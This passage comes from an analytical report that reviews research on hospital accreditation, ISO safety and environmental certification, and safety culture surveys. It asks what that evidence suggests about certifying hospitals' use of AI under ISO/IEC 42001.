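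The standard most strongly linked to fewer deaths was the one on noticing when a patient's condition becomes critical and acting on it. After adjustment, the odds of death were 33% lower in hospitals that met this standard than in those that didn't. Among patients who arrived with one of 15 acutely dangerous conditions, the odds were about half as high. Meeting the standard on reacting promptly to test results, which sounds equally important, was linked to almost no difference in deaths.

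Only three hospitals failed each of these standards, so a few troubled hospitals could explain the whole pattern. A hospital that doesn't notice its patients getting worse probably has other faults. Still, accreditors could use this kind of research to identify the most informative standards, inspect those more thoroughly and drop some of the others. Aarhus University quoted Falstie-Jensen as recommending a lean approach like this.

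### The end of the Danish programme

Denmark cut the number of standards in its hospital accreditation programme from 104 to 82 in 2012, then abolished the programme for public hospitals in 2015. Ellis, Nicolaisen and colleagues (2020), in *Accreditation as a management tool*, describe an intense political debate in which critics said that accreditation took up time that staff should have spent with patients. The politicians who ended the programme said that it had improved care, but that hospitals now needed something with less documentation.

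In 2016, Ellis and colleagues surveyed 1,095 managers of public hospitals about the abandoned programme, and about half replied. Of those who replied, 73% agreed that it had helped to improve patient safety and 75% that it had helped to standardise care, but only 42% that it had helped to improve care. Managers are better able to tell whether their hospital became more orderly than whether fewer patients died as a result, and those who had put years of work into the programme may have been reluctant to say that the work was wasted.

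If accreditation had been keeping standards up, care should have got worse, or at least improved more slowly, after Denmark abolished it for hospitals. No published study appears to have checked whether patients fared differently. But when accreditation became compulsory for Danish family doctors in 2016, researchers set up a randomised trial that compared practices due for accreditation that year with practices that had to wait until 2018. It involved 1,252 practices, over 60 times as many organisations as the South African trial.

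### Why two reviews disagree

Brubakk and colleagues concluded in 2015 that there was too little evidence to support hospital accreditation. Six years later, Hussein and colleagues found "reasonable evidence" that meeting accreditation standards improves hospitals' performance. New research partly explains the difference, since 52 of the 76 studies in the later review appeared between 2015 and 2019. The two teams also had very different ideas of what counts as evidence.

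Brubakk and colleagues accepted only studies that could plausibly separate the effect of accreditation from other factors, such as trials or before-and-after comparisons with a control group. Of the 20 papers they read in full, three were earlier reviews, and the only original study to qualify was the South African trial. They rejected four studies for lacking a control group and two for measuring results only once.

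Hussein and colleagues reviewed 76 quantitative studies of any design. Of these, 29 compared hospitals at a single point in time and 30 compared results before and after accreditation. Twenty-one of the 76 covered only one hospital. The reviewers set aside the seven weakest studies and classified each of the others by whether most of its results were significantly favourable. On patients' clinical outcomes, 15 studies were positive, five were neutral and none was negative.

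Counting studies this way makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A small survey of one hospital counts as much as a national study, and the size of an effect doesn't affect the total. If most of the studies share a weakness, adding more of them doesn't strengthen the evidence. Researchers and journals may also be less interested in results that show no effect.

*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after they were accredited. Staffing and the mix of patients had not changed significantly, and deaths were lower in hospitals that met the standards for patient care. But the study had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison, and treatment of heart attacks and strokes has been improving everywhere, so deaths might have fallen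 anyway. *The association between first-time accreditation and the delivery of recommended care* found that hospitals in the Faroe Islands gave patients more of the recommended care after their first accreditation, but it also had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison. The Faroese hospitals had never had a systematic programme to improve quality, so they may have had a lot of room to improve.

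Strict rules about which studies to include can leave a reviewer with only one poor trial, even though some research without random assignment is better. *Accreditation as a quality-improving policy tool* used six rounds of a national survey of Egyptian women and matched each woman to her nearest health facilities. Using difference-in-differences, it found that accreditation improved care during childbirth and reduced illness among children, though the benefits seemed to weaken over time. The facilities provided services such as family planning and care for mothers, so the results may not apply to large hospitals, but they are among the better evidence that accreditation can affect health.

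The two reviews differ less on deaths than their conclusions suggest. Hussein and colleagues call the evidence on mortality contradictory, and the favourable studies all come from two programmes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. They found no link between accreditation and readmissions or patient satisfaction. They were more confident that accreditation shortens patients' stays and improves the care that staff provide. At least one of them was affiliated with Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor, a possible conflict of interest, although they are frank about where the evidence is weak.

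They also found one consistent harm, increased stress among hospital staff. Accreditation takes up staff time and money too, and Brubakk and colleagues warn that it may lead hospitals to neglect more urgent safety problems. A programme with no effect on patients would therefore still do some harm.

### What carries over to AI

Hospitals that seek a certificate for their use of AI will almost certainly meet more of its requirements than they did before. If a reviewer asks for an inventory of AI tools and a committee that approves them, most applicants will soon have both. The South African hospitals greatly improved their scores even though many of them lacked basic supplies, and compiling an inventory is easier than making the improvements they made.

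Certification could plausibly improve everyday practice, but this is less certain. The Danish results suggest that the gains would be largest where practice is worst, such as in hospitals that have never tested a model on their own patients, but those hospitals may not seek a voluntary certificate.

The evidence from hospitals doesn't justify promising that certification will prevent deaths or injuries from AI. It is also too limited to dismiss certification, since no trial has measured deaths and the largest American comparison included no uninspected hospitals. AI certification has better prospects than hospital accreditation in one respect, because a first inspection could find more problems. A state-inspected American hospital has already met a long list of general safety rules, while a hospital without an AI certificate may never have had an outsider look at how it uses AI.

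AI certification has worse prospects than hospital accreditation in one respect, because the practices it encourages have much less research behind them. Many of the steps that the Danish researchers counted, such as giving stroke patients anti-clotting drugs, are known to help patients. If accreditation gets doctors to take those steps more often, some patients will probably benefit even if no study is large enough to detect it. But nobody has shown that hospitals with an AI committee make fewer errors with AI, so a rise in the number of committees would be very weak evidence that patients are safer.

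Researchers studying AI certification would also do better to count specific errors, such as missed cancers, than to compare hospitals' overall death rates. Most hospital deaths are unrelated to AI, so even excellent certification would hardly change the overall rate. Ordinary accreditation covers so much of a hospital's work that it has no such obvious measure.

Denmark's experience also supports Langenbucher's argument for publishing what an auditor examined. Every public hospital there got some form of accreditation in the first round, so the useful information was in the surveyors' reports, which recorded the standards each hospital had failed to meet.

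## Whether ISO-certified firms are safer

Any organisation can apply for an ISO management system certificate, so researchers can study its effects in factories, warehouses and building firms as well as hospitals. Workplace injuries provide the best test, because many governments count them whether or not the employer is certified. The main standard for certifying workplace safety used to be OHSAS 18001, which certification bodies drew up in 1999. The very similar ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018.

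### What an ISO auditor checks

Suppose forklift trucks in a warehouse keep hitting people, and the owner applies for an ISO 45001 certificate. The owner must list the warehouse's hazards, decide how to control each one, train staff and write down who is responsible. Managers must consult the workers, who often know most about the dangers. The owner must also arrange internal audits to check that staff follow the written procedures. After an accident, the owner must take corrective action by finding the cause, removing it and checking later that the remedy worked.

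The outside auditor samples this work. She might pick a collision from March, read the warehouse's investigation of it, and check on site whether the recommended barrier is there. If it isn't, she records a "nonconformity", which the warehouse has to correct. She doesn't fail a warehouse for having too many collisions, so one with twelve a year can pass if it investigated them all and acted on what it found. A warehouse can also fail because nobody did the internal audits, even if it had no collisions.

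Martin Cottam, who chaired ISO's committee on workplace safety, acknowledges in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA, that certification does not in itself require any particular level of safety, and that critics sometimes object to this. Defenders can answer that a warehouse that properly investigates twelve collisions should have fewer the next year, which can be checked against injury records.

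### Injuries at certified American workplaces

The best evidence for the defenders comes from Viswanathan and colleagues, who obtained confidential records of OHSAS 18001 certificates from some of the world's largest certifiers. They matched the records, which cover 1995 to 2016, to the injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects from individual workplaces. Private employers must answer the BLS survey by law, so they can't hide a certified factory's bad year by declining to take part. The figures also distinguish a company's certified factories from its uncertified ones.

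A certified chemical plant and an uncertified bookshop differ in many ways besides certification, so the researchers used propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each workplace was to seek a certificate from characteristics such as its size and industry. It then pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had a similar estimated likelihood. The researchers compared the two groups for several years before and after certification, as Michael Toffel, one of the researchers, explains in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

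Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Viswanathan and colleagues also estimate that certification itself reduced total injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. For example, if a certified factory and its match both started with ten injuries a year and the match later had nine, the certified factory would have had about seven.

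As with hospitals, a change of manager could explain both the certificate and the improvement. The BLS injury figures may also be unreliable because they come from employers' own records. David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, told Congress that BLS estimates its survey captures only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. According to BLS, possible reasons include workers' fear of reporting an injury and employers' confusion about the rules.

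Small changes in reporting could greatly affect recorded injury rates. Suppose a factory has 20 injuries a year and records half of them. If managers anxious to keep their certificate discourage reports, and the factory then records only 40%, its official total falls from ten to eight, a 20% reduction, even though just as many workers are hurt. Better record-keeping could also hide a real improvement, as it can in hospitals, so the true effect of certification may be smaller or larger than a recorded 20% fall suggests.

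BSI, which sells certification, says the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. That is enough to study common injuries but not the rarest ones, and LRQA reports that an early draft's estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise. BSI also claims that the research "was able to conclusively prove" that a safety standard benefits an organisation's growth and development as a whole, but injury figures cannot show that.

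Cottam points out that the research doesn't show what the certified workplaces changed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, in which David Levine and Toffel found that injury rates declined slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality rather than safety. Orderly procedures may prevent some accidents even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. But companies that seek any certificate may also be improving in several ways at once, which could account for part of the 20%.

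### Denmark, Spain and Iran

Danish researchers found that workplaces seeking safety certification were already safer, but did not find that injuries fell afterwards. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 similar ones that didn't, using a national insurance register for 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Their relative risk of having any reportable accident did not fall either.

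If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20%, the gap would have grown from 14% to about 31%. The margin of error for the later measured gap is 3% to 25%, so an effect as large as the American one seems unlikely in Denmark, though the earlier figure is also uncertain.

Dyreborg and colleagues think the early gap arose either because careful workplaces choose certification or because workplaces improve while they prepare for it. Two years is a long time to prepare, so the first explanation seems more likely. But if some firms did start preparing that early, the comparison would miss part of the benefit. European Union law also requires every employer to assess workplace risks, so a Danish firm may have less to change than an American one.

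Certified firms can look dangerous because of the work they do. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues analysed a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of which held OHSAS 18001 certificates. About 45% of building firms had one, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Branches of the economy with more minor and serious accidents tended to have a larger share of certified firms, with correlations of about 0.62 across 51 branches.

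| Accidents per 1,000 employees in Spain | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, but with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in death rates was statistically significant, and certified firms had the higher rate. This is weak evidence that certification makes firms less safe, because the figures are averages of each firm's rate. A single death in a firm with five employees would add about 0.1 to the average for all certified firms. Mining and manufacturing was the only sector with a significant difference in deaths, and a few accidents in small firms could have produced it.

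After adjustment for size and broad industry, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but the difference in serious accidents was not significant. The largest gap was in building, where certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. But the certified builders were bigger, and bigger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that firms in dangerous trades seek the certificate to look respectable. Their evidence compares whole industries, so it is consistent with the American finding that, among similar workplaces, the safer ones apply. A buyer would learn more about the certificate by comparing a certified builder with an uncertified builder than with an uncertified insurance office, because building is more dangerous than office work.

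A much smaller study, Ghahramani and Summala's *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (2017), found no clear effect. It tracked three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009. In one certified company, the average injury rate fell from about 16 per 100 employees a year before certification to about 5 afterwards. In the other two certified companies it hardly changed, and an analysis of all six companies found no significant benefit. The rate at the company that improved was already falling before it was certified in 2002, from 20 in 1999 to 16 in 2001.

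The Iranian study could easily have missed a 20% reduction. The two certified companies that didn't improve had only seven or eight injuries a year each. At that rate, by the standard formula for comparing two groups, you would need roughly 45 company-years in each group to detect a reduction that size. The three certified companies together had 16 full years after certification.

The American and Iranian results may also differ because companies recorded injuries and used the standard differently. Ghahramani and Summala suspect that some injuries never reached the safety departments, or that companies deliberately left them out, especially after certification. The six companies' own records showed an average injury rate more than 20 times the official national rate, which suggests that a count can depend heavily on who keeps it. The researchers also doubt that applying the standard mechanically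 can make a company safe.

### Audit schemes in Canada

Canadian provinces have voluntary schemes that use the same general approach as ISO certification but don't award ISO certificates. Ontario's public insurer for workplace injuries launched one shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) matched 1,680 participating firms with similar firms outside the scheme and followed them for four years. The researchers found limited evidence that injuries fell overall. When they excluded COVID-19 claims, injuries that caused lost working time fell by 19% in manufacturing and by 8% in larger firms, compared with the matched firms. They found no clear reduction in health care, construction or smaller firms.

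The manufacturing result is close to the American estimate, but researchers who divide firms into many groups will find some differences by chance. The health care result is a reason not to assume that a hospital would benefit as much as a factory. Injuries to hospital workers also have different causes from injuries to patients, so even a good result would not have shown whether certification protects patients.

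Results were better in British Columbia, where firms certified under the province's scheme had serious injury rates 12% to 17% lower than other firms between 2005 and 2012, according to IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. The largest reductions were in forestry and construction, the most hazardous industries. The construction result conflicts with Ontario's. Certified firms and other firms did not differ in their rates of injuries that led to medical claims but no time off work.

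Money may be part of the explanation in such schemes. Employers in Alberta can save up to 20% on their insurance premiums if they bring the cost of injury claims below a predicted target, according to *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*. The discount gives them a reason to prevent injuries, which an ISO certificate alone doesn't, but it also gives them a reason to discourage claims.

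The research has improved since 2007, when Robson, Clarke and colleagues reviewed it in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. They found 13 studies good enough to use, only one of them of high quality. The results were generally favourable and none was negative, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend such systems or to advise against them. The American study justifies more optimism now, at least about common injuries, but the Danish one is a good reason not to promise a 20% reduction everywhere.

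There is less evidence on ISO 45001 itself. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used data from 100 organisations and found fewer injuries and deaths in the certified ones, but the difference may have existed before certification.

### What managers report about ISO 14001

Researchers have studied the environmental standard ISO 14001 much more often, but usually by asking managers whether it works. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) reviewed the 94 papers from two decades of research that met their quality standards. Most of the results were favourable.

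| Result of adopting ISO 14001 | Papers that examined it | Share that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental law | 14 | 100% |
| The firm's image and outside relationships | 22 | 91% |
| Less waste, or better management of it | 19 | 84% |
| Less air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Less water contamination | 6 | 33% |

The reviewers warn that the methods tend to produce "quite predictable and optimistic results". In 81% of the papers, the researchers measured the environmental effect by asking people what they thought. They used databases such as official pollution records in only 14%. About three quarters of the papers that identified who answered had surveyed environmental managers, who are often in charge of the system they are judging. Only 17% of all the papers addressed the risk that people would give flattering answers.

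These answers have some value, because a firm's environmental manager may know more than anyone else about its pollution. But a manager who spent two years introducing ISO 14001 has an obvious reason to remember it as a success. Few of the researchers asked workers, who might remember it differently. The countries covered were also unrepresentative. Only 11% of the papers featured China, even though it had about 35% of the world's certificates and some earlier research had questioned the professionalism of certain Chinese certifiers.

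In workplace safety research, the answer can depend on what researchers measure. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that those with a certified safety system reported doing more for safety than the others, in both their procedures and practical measures. But Dyreborg and colleagues counted accidents and found no further improvement after certification. The extra effort may have begun before certification, or it may have been less effective than managers believed.

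Eleven of the papers that Boiral and colleagues reviewed found firms that had adopted ISO 14001 superficially. Aravind and Christmann (2011) measured how superficial adoption affects environmental performance. They found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified facilities. Their main finding, as summarised by Ferron Vilchez (2016), was that certified firms did no better than uncertified ones if they had put little time or money into maintaining their environmental systems. Facilities that applied the standard thoroughly performed better than uncertified ones.

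Thorough facilities may have better managers who would have cut pollution anyway. The finding still gives buyers a reason to ask how a firm uses the standard, not just whether it holds a certificate. The 20% fall in American injuries could likewise be an average of large reductions at some workplaces and none at others.

A firm's customers influence how seriously it takes a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply, depending on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties the firms expected and their own capabilities. A hospital's patients can't monitor its use of AI like this. Insurers and health authorities could, but only if they kept asking about it after the hospital was certified.

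Boiral and colleagues found that success also depends on management support, employee involvement and how well the standard fits existing work. An auditor can check some of this by talking to staff. Management support is harder to judge, because managers who want the certificate will express support while the auditor is there.

### Firms that give up their certificates

Many firms decide that a certificate isn't worth keeping. *Decertification from international management standards*, a review of 54 papers by Podrecca, Sartor and Nassimbeni, reports that Europe had more than 500,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2010 and fewer than 400,000 in 2017. The most common reasons for dropping a certificate were the cost and paperwork of keeping it (25 papers) and a lack of commercial benefit (23 papers). Ten papers reported that firms had seen no improvement in their operations. Seven described firms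 that had absorbed the standard so well that they no longer needed a certificate.

A firm that has dropped its certificate may therefore be careless, or it may be good enough to manage without one. Some firms keep all their procedures and just stop paying for outside audits. Others keep the parts that help with daily work, such as staff training and emergency plans, and drop internal audits, detailed records and plans for improvement. A hospital that did this with AI would keep teaching radiologists to use the X-ray program, but might no longer check whether the program was getting worse.

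Firms that give up their certificates could provide a useful test. If a safety certificate keeps injuries down, injuries should gradually rise after a firm drops it, unless the firm keeps the practices that prevented them. But only 11 of the 54 papers examined how giving up a certificate affected a firm's performance, and none of those measured injuries. Most looked at profits, sales or productivity. Some firms did worse financially, some did better, and others showed no change.

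### From forklift accidents to AI errors

An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 also has to audit itself and correct its mistakes. Supporters can therefore hope that AI errors will fall, as injuries did in the United States, but corrective action works only on errors that someone notices and knows how to fix.

When a forklift hits a worker, the worker and the people nearby know at once, and an investigator can look at the skid marks and ask the driver what happened. There is also good research on how to prevent such injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* draws on 100 studies and finds that engineering controls, such as guards on machines, reduce injuries more than other approaches do. If a warehouse that has twelve collisions a year puts up a barrier between forklifts and people, it will have a fair idea within a year or two whether the barrier works.

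Suppose the X-ray program ranks a scan with a tumour low and the radiologist doesn't look at it closely. The error may go unnoticed for a year. Even a hospital that learns of it will struggle to find the cause, because the program may be flawed, the scanner may have produced a poor image, or the radiologist may have been tired. The hospital usually can't retrain the program itself, and it can't repeat the evening to see what would have helped.

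The hospital might then send radiologists a memo reminding them to be careful with low-ranked scans. An ISO auditor would find a recorded incident, an investigation and a corrective action, and could reasonably accept all three. Nobody would know whether the memo made another missed tumour less likely. The hospital could do better by having a second radiologist read a sample of low-ranked scans, which might find several errors for every one found by chance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital decides whether that is worth the cost.

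Employers also have a stronger reason to prevent injuries than hospitals have to prevent unnoticed AI errors. An injured worker misses work, may claim compensation and can raise the firm's insurance premium. A missed tumour may cost the hospital nothing if nobody connects it with the AI. The same management system may therefore achieve less for AI, even in an organisation that applies it honestly.

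Data security is closer to AI than forklift trucks are, because it also concerns software that changes often. Its main certificate, ISO 27001, would be a useful comparison if researchers could tell whether holders suffer fewer data breaches. But a company may not notice a data theft for months, and one that monitors its network carefully will discover more thefts than a careless one. Large companies also hold more data worth stealing and may be more likely to seek a certificate. A simple count of known breaches could therefore make certified companies look worse than they are. The research on firms that drop certificates doesn't help either, since none of the 54 papers that Podrecca and colleagues reviewed covers ISO 27001.

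Researchers don't yet have the kind of data on AI that made the American injury study possible. The US government had been collecting injury figures from certified and uncertified workplaces under the same rules for two decades. No authority collects comparable figures on hospitals' AI errors. Until one does, a certified hospital can show that it corrected the errors it found, but not that it made fewer errors than uncertified hospitals.

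ISO/IEC 42001 is likely to work best on mistakes that are common and easy to see. If a hospital's chatbot gives patients the wrong appointment time forty times a month, staff will hear about it. They can trace the mistakes to an outdated calendar, correct it and see the complaints stop. Rare and serious failures are harder to prevent this way, even in industry. Ghahramani and Summala cite a large explosion at an Esso plant to show that a safety management system doesn't guarantee against severe accidents. A factory can cut its sprains and burns by a fifth without making an explosion less likely. Similarly, a hospital can correct every wrong appointment time without fixing an X-ray program that misses tumours.

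## Whether safety culture surveys predict harm

Explosions are rare and missed tumours are hard to detect, so counting them is not a quick way to judge an organisation's safety. Safety researchers often survey staff instead to measure safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that affect how staff handle risk. The term caught on after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that formal procedures weren't enough without such a culture. An accreditor could survey a hospital's staff in a few weeks. Surveys would be a cheap way to check organisations that deploy AI, if those with low scores go on to have more accidents.

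### How answers become a score

In one common hospital questionnaire, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), staff rate statements about their ward and hospital on a five-point scale. *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Item Descriptive Statistics* shows that the share of positive answers depends heavily on the question. It was 75% for whether staff speak up freely about something that may harm a patient, but only 45% for whether they feel free to question people with more authority. Scoring is reversed for negative statements such as "Staff are afraid to ask questions when something does not seem right", on which 62% gave the reassuring answer.

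The other common questionnaire grew partly out of aviation. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, tested it on 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. A quarter of its questions come from a survey of attitudes to flight management, according to *Validation study of the Amharic version Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*. They cover teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, stress, management and working conditions. (Strictly, "climate" means what staff perceive and can report, and "culture" includes what lies beneath it, but many researchers use the words interchangeably.)

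*Longer work experience and age associated with safety attitudes*, a survey of Swedish operating room nurses, explains the usual scoring of its questionnaire. Answers from 1 to 5 become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A nurse whose answers average 75 or more counts as having a positive attitude, so if 12 of a ward's 20 nurses reach 75, the ward scores 60%. But *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?* used the same questionnaire and counted the share of people who agreed with each statement, so two hospitals that both report 60% may have calculated it differently. Averages can also hide disagreement. A ward where everyone answers 3 has the same average as one where half the staff answer 1 and half answer 5.

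### Scores and harm in hospitals

Most studies find less harm in hospitals with better safety culture scores. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, reviewed 34 studies and report a link in 76% of them. However, a 2013 review they cite pooled ten studies of acute care and found no significant link, and another earlier review found only a few significant links with outcomes that depend heavily on nursing.

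The figure of 76% overstates how well the surveys predict harm, because many of the studies tested several parts of a questionnaire against several kinds of harm, and a single match could count as a success. In 44 American intensive care units for newborns, better scores were associated with fewer infections but not with any of the other eight outcomes measured. In a study of nine American hospitals, units with better teamwork scores had fewer falls, but units whose staff felt better supported by management had more falls.

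One of the larger studies covers 179 American hospitals. It compared 15 measures of culture with a combined rate of eight complications, such as birth injuries and transfusion reactions, and allowed for each hospital's size and ownership. Seven of the 15 measures had a statistically significant link with the complication rate, with standardised coefficients between −0.15 and −0.41. A coefficient of −0.41 means that hospitals one standard deviation above average on that measure had complication rates about 0.41 standard deviations below average. However, the complications all dated from 2005, and the hospitals ran nearly all the surveys in 2005 and 2006, so any survey that came after the complications can't have predicted them.

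Small studies tend to report much stronger links. In seven Minnesota hospitals, the correlations between parts of the survey and infections after colon surgery ranged from −0.76 to −0.96. With so few hospitals, only correlations stronger than about 0.75 are statistically significant, so any significant result will look like a very strong link. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth*, from 2026, found fewer harmful outcomes in Brazilian maternity hospitals with higher scores, but it covered only six hospitals and tested only for a link in the expected direction.

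The staff who rate the culture sometimes also supply the figures on harm, which can by itself create a link between the two. A nurse who is unhappy with the managers may give low marks on every question and also remember more errors. In seven of the 34 studies, nurses estimated from memory how often patients had come to harm, and six of the seven found a link. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* has the same weakness. Staff who rated feedback about errors more highly also rated their hospital as safer overall (a correlation of 0.29), but both ratings came from the same questionnaire, and the study did not count actual harm.

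This can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the other 27 studies in the review, which mostly used patients' records, registers or reports made at the time, 20 found a link. In 22 American hospitals, for instance, higher ratings from surgeons and nurses went with fewer complications recorded in the charts of 24,117 surgical patients.

The evidence on deaths is mixed. A study of 171 American hospitals found no significant link between survey scores and deaths within 30 days, and neither did a study of surgery in 52 hospitals. But in 20 Norwegian hospitals, more emergency patients died within a week where staff rated the safety climate lower. The largest study, of 600 American hospitals and about 850,000 patients, found fewer deaths where scores were higher, though the scores did not help predict deaths any further once the researchers adjusted for nurses' working environment. Hospitals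 with enough nurses and decent managers may get both good scores and good results, so a survey may partly measure how pleasant a hospital is to work in.

A department with a better safety culture score can even have more adverse events. *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?* (Farup, 2015) compared two medical departments in Norway, using questionnaires from 185 employees and the records of 272 patients. The department with the lower score (3.62 out of 5, against 3.90) had fewer adverse events. Two departments are weak evidence, and their patients may have differed. But staff with high standards may also rate their own department harshly, and a certifier that compared the two scores would have preferred the department with more adverse events.

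### Factories and nuclear plants

Industrial researchers have studied the question for longer. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace safety*, combined 90 studies from steel mills, offshore platforms, hospitals and other workplaces. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39 for groups of workers but only −0.14 for individuals. The difference makes sense, because whether one worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, some of which averages out across a group.

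The link also holds for recorded injuries. In studies of groups, the correlation was −0.42 when injuries were taken from medical or official records and −0.21 when workers reported their own. The second figure comes from only two small samples, so the link may not be stronger for recorded injuries. But there is no sign that it depends on asking the same people about both safety culture and injuries.

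Nuclear power offers a good test because American plants must record much more than injuries. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 63 sites, nearly every nuclear plant in the country, in the summer of 2010. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and got 2,876 usable replies, or about 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". They averaged the answers into one score per site and compared it with the site's record for 2010 and 2011.

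| Correlation with the site's culture score | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workers' accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

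An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, and complaints to the regulator may come from the same unhappy staff who gave low scores. But plants record shutdowns and chemical impurities regardless of what their workers think of management.

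Workers' accidents had no significant link with the survey score in either year, though the link in the later year only narrowly missed significance. Morrow and colleagues suggest that accident rates are less relevant to a plant's safety culture than their other measures. The survey questions were about nuclear safety, and staff can run a reactor carefully but still have everyday accidents, such as tripping on the stairs.

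Morrow and colleagues also entered nine parts of the survey into one equation, and report that together these explained 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the same-year measures. But with 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15% on average. After a standard correction for this, the share of variation explained in next year's shutdowns falls from 20% to 6%.

### Whether low scores come before the harm

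Low survey scores and injuries may be linked because accidents lower scores, rather than because a poor culture causes accidents. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured will probably be less likely to agree that managers put safety first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. At the group level, scores had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones. Both explanations therefore have some support, and neither is clearly stronger.

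The link between survey scores and later injuries also varied widely. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation would fall between −0.65 and 0.18 in 95% of settings, so in some workplaces a survey may not predict injuries at all. The link weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and most of the studies covered about a year or less. An AI certificate that lasted two or three years would rely on the survey for longer than most of this evidence covers.

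Even a correct forecast may add little to what a certifier already knows. Dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous, so last year's injuries help to predict this year's. Suppose the correlation between one year's injuries and the next is 0.6. Using the two figures from Beus and colleagues, the link between the score and later injuries, among workplaces with the same past record, would be:

[−0.24 − (−0.29 × 0.6)] / √[(1 − 0.29²) × (1 − 0.6²)] = −0.09

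The 0.6 is invented, and the survey would look more useful if the figure were lower. But the calculation shows why researchers need to control for past harm, which a simple correlation doesn't do. A survey should be most valuable where nobody has a reliable record of past harm, as is the case with hospitals' use of AI.

Few studies follow organisations for long, and only 12 of the 90 that Christian and colleagues combined were longitudinal. In a five-year study that Morrow and colleagues describe, workers' behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but the safety climate did not. Climate may still affect accidents indirectly, by changing workers' motivation and then their behaviour. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* measured climate before complications, using a 2004 survey of staff at 91 American hospitals and patients' records from 2005. It found fewer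 complications where the overall climate had been better. It didn't track changes in climate or complications, so a lasting difference between the hospitals could explain the result.

Changes over time would be more persuasive if researchers could tell what caused them. According to AHRQ, the agency behind the American hospital survey, a children's hospital in Ohio raised its scores over four years while serious safety events and deaths fell. Over the same period, it also trained about 10,000 employees in preventing errors and made many other improvements. These efforts could have improved both the survey answers and the care without one affecting the other.

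### How well a score sorts organisations

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.3 means that survey scores account for 9% of the variation in harm between organisations, and other factors, including luck, account for the rest. A score can also be judged by how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen organisations has less harm. If both measures follow a bell curve, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the size of the correlation.

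| Evidence | Correlation | Variation explained | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| Groups, later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Nuclear plants, next year's shutdowns (Morrow and colleagues) | −0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Groups, all accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 15% | 63% |

Compared with a coin toss, which would be right half the time, safety culture surveys predict harm too poorly to justify certifying one hospital and refusing another. There is also no obvious place to set the pass mark. Morrow and colleagues note that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that researchers disagree about whether such a threshold is possible.

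### When a certificate depends on the score

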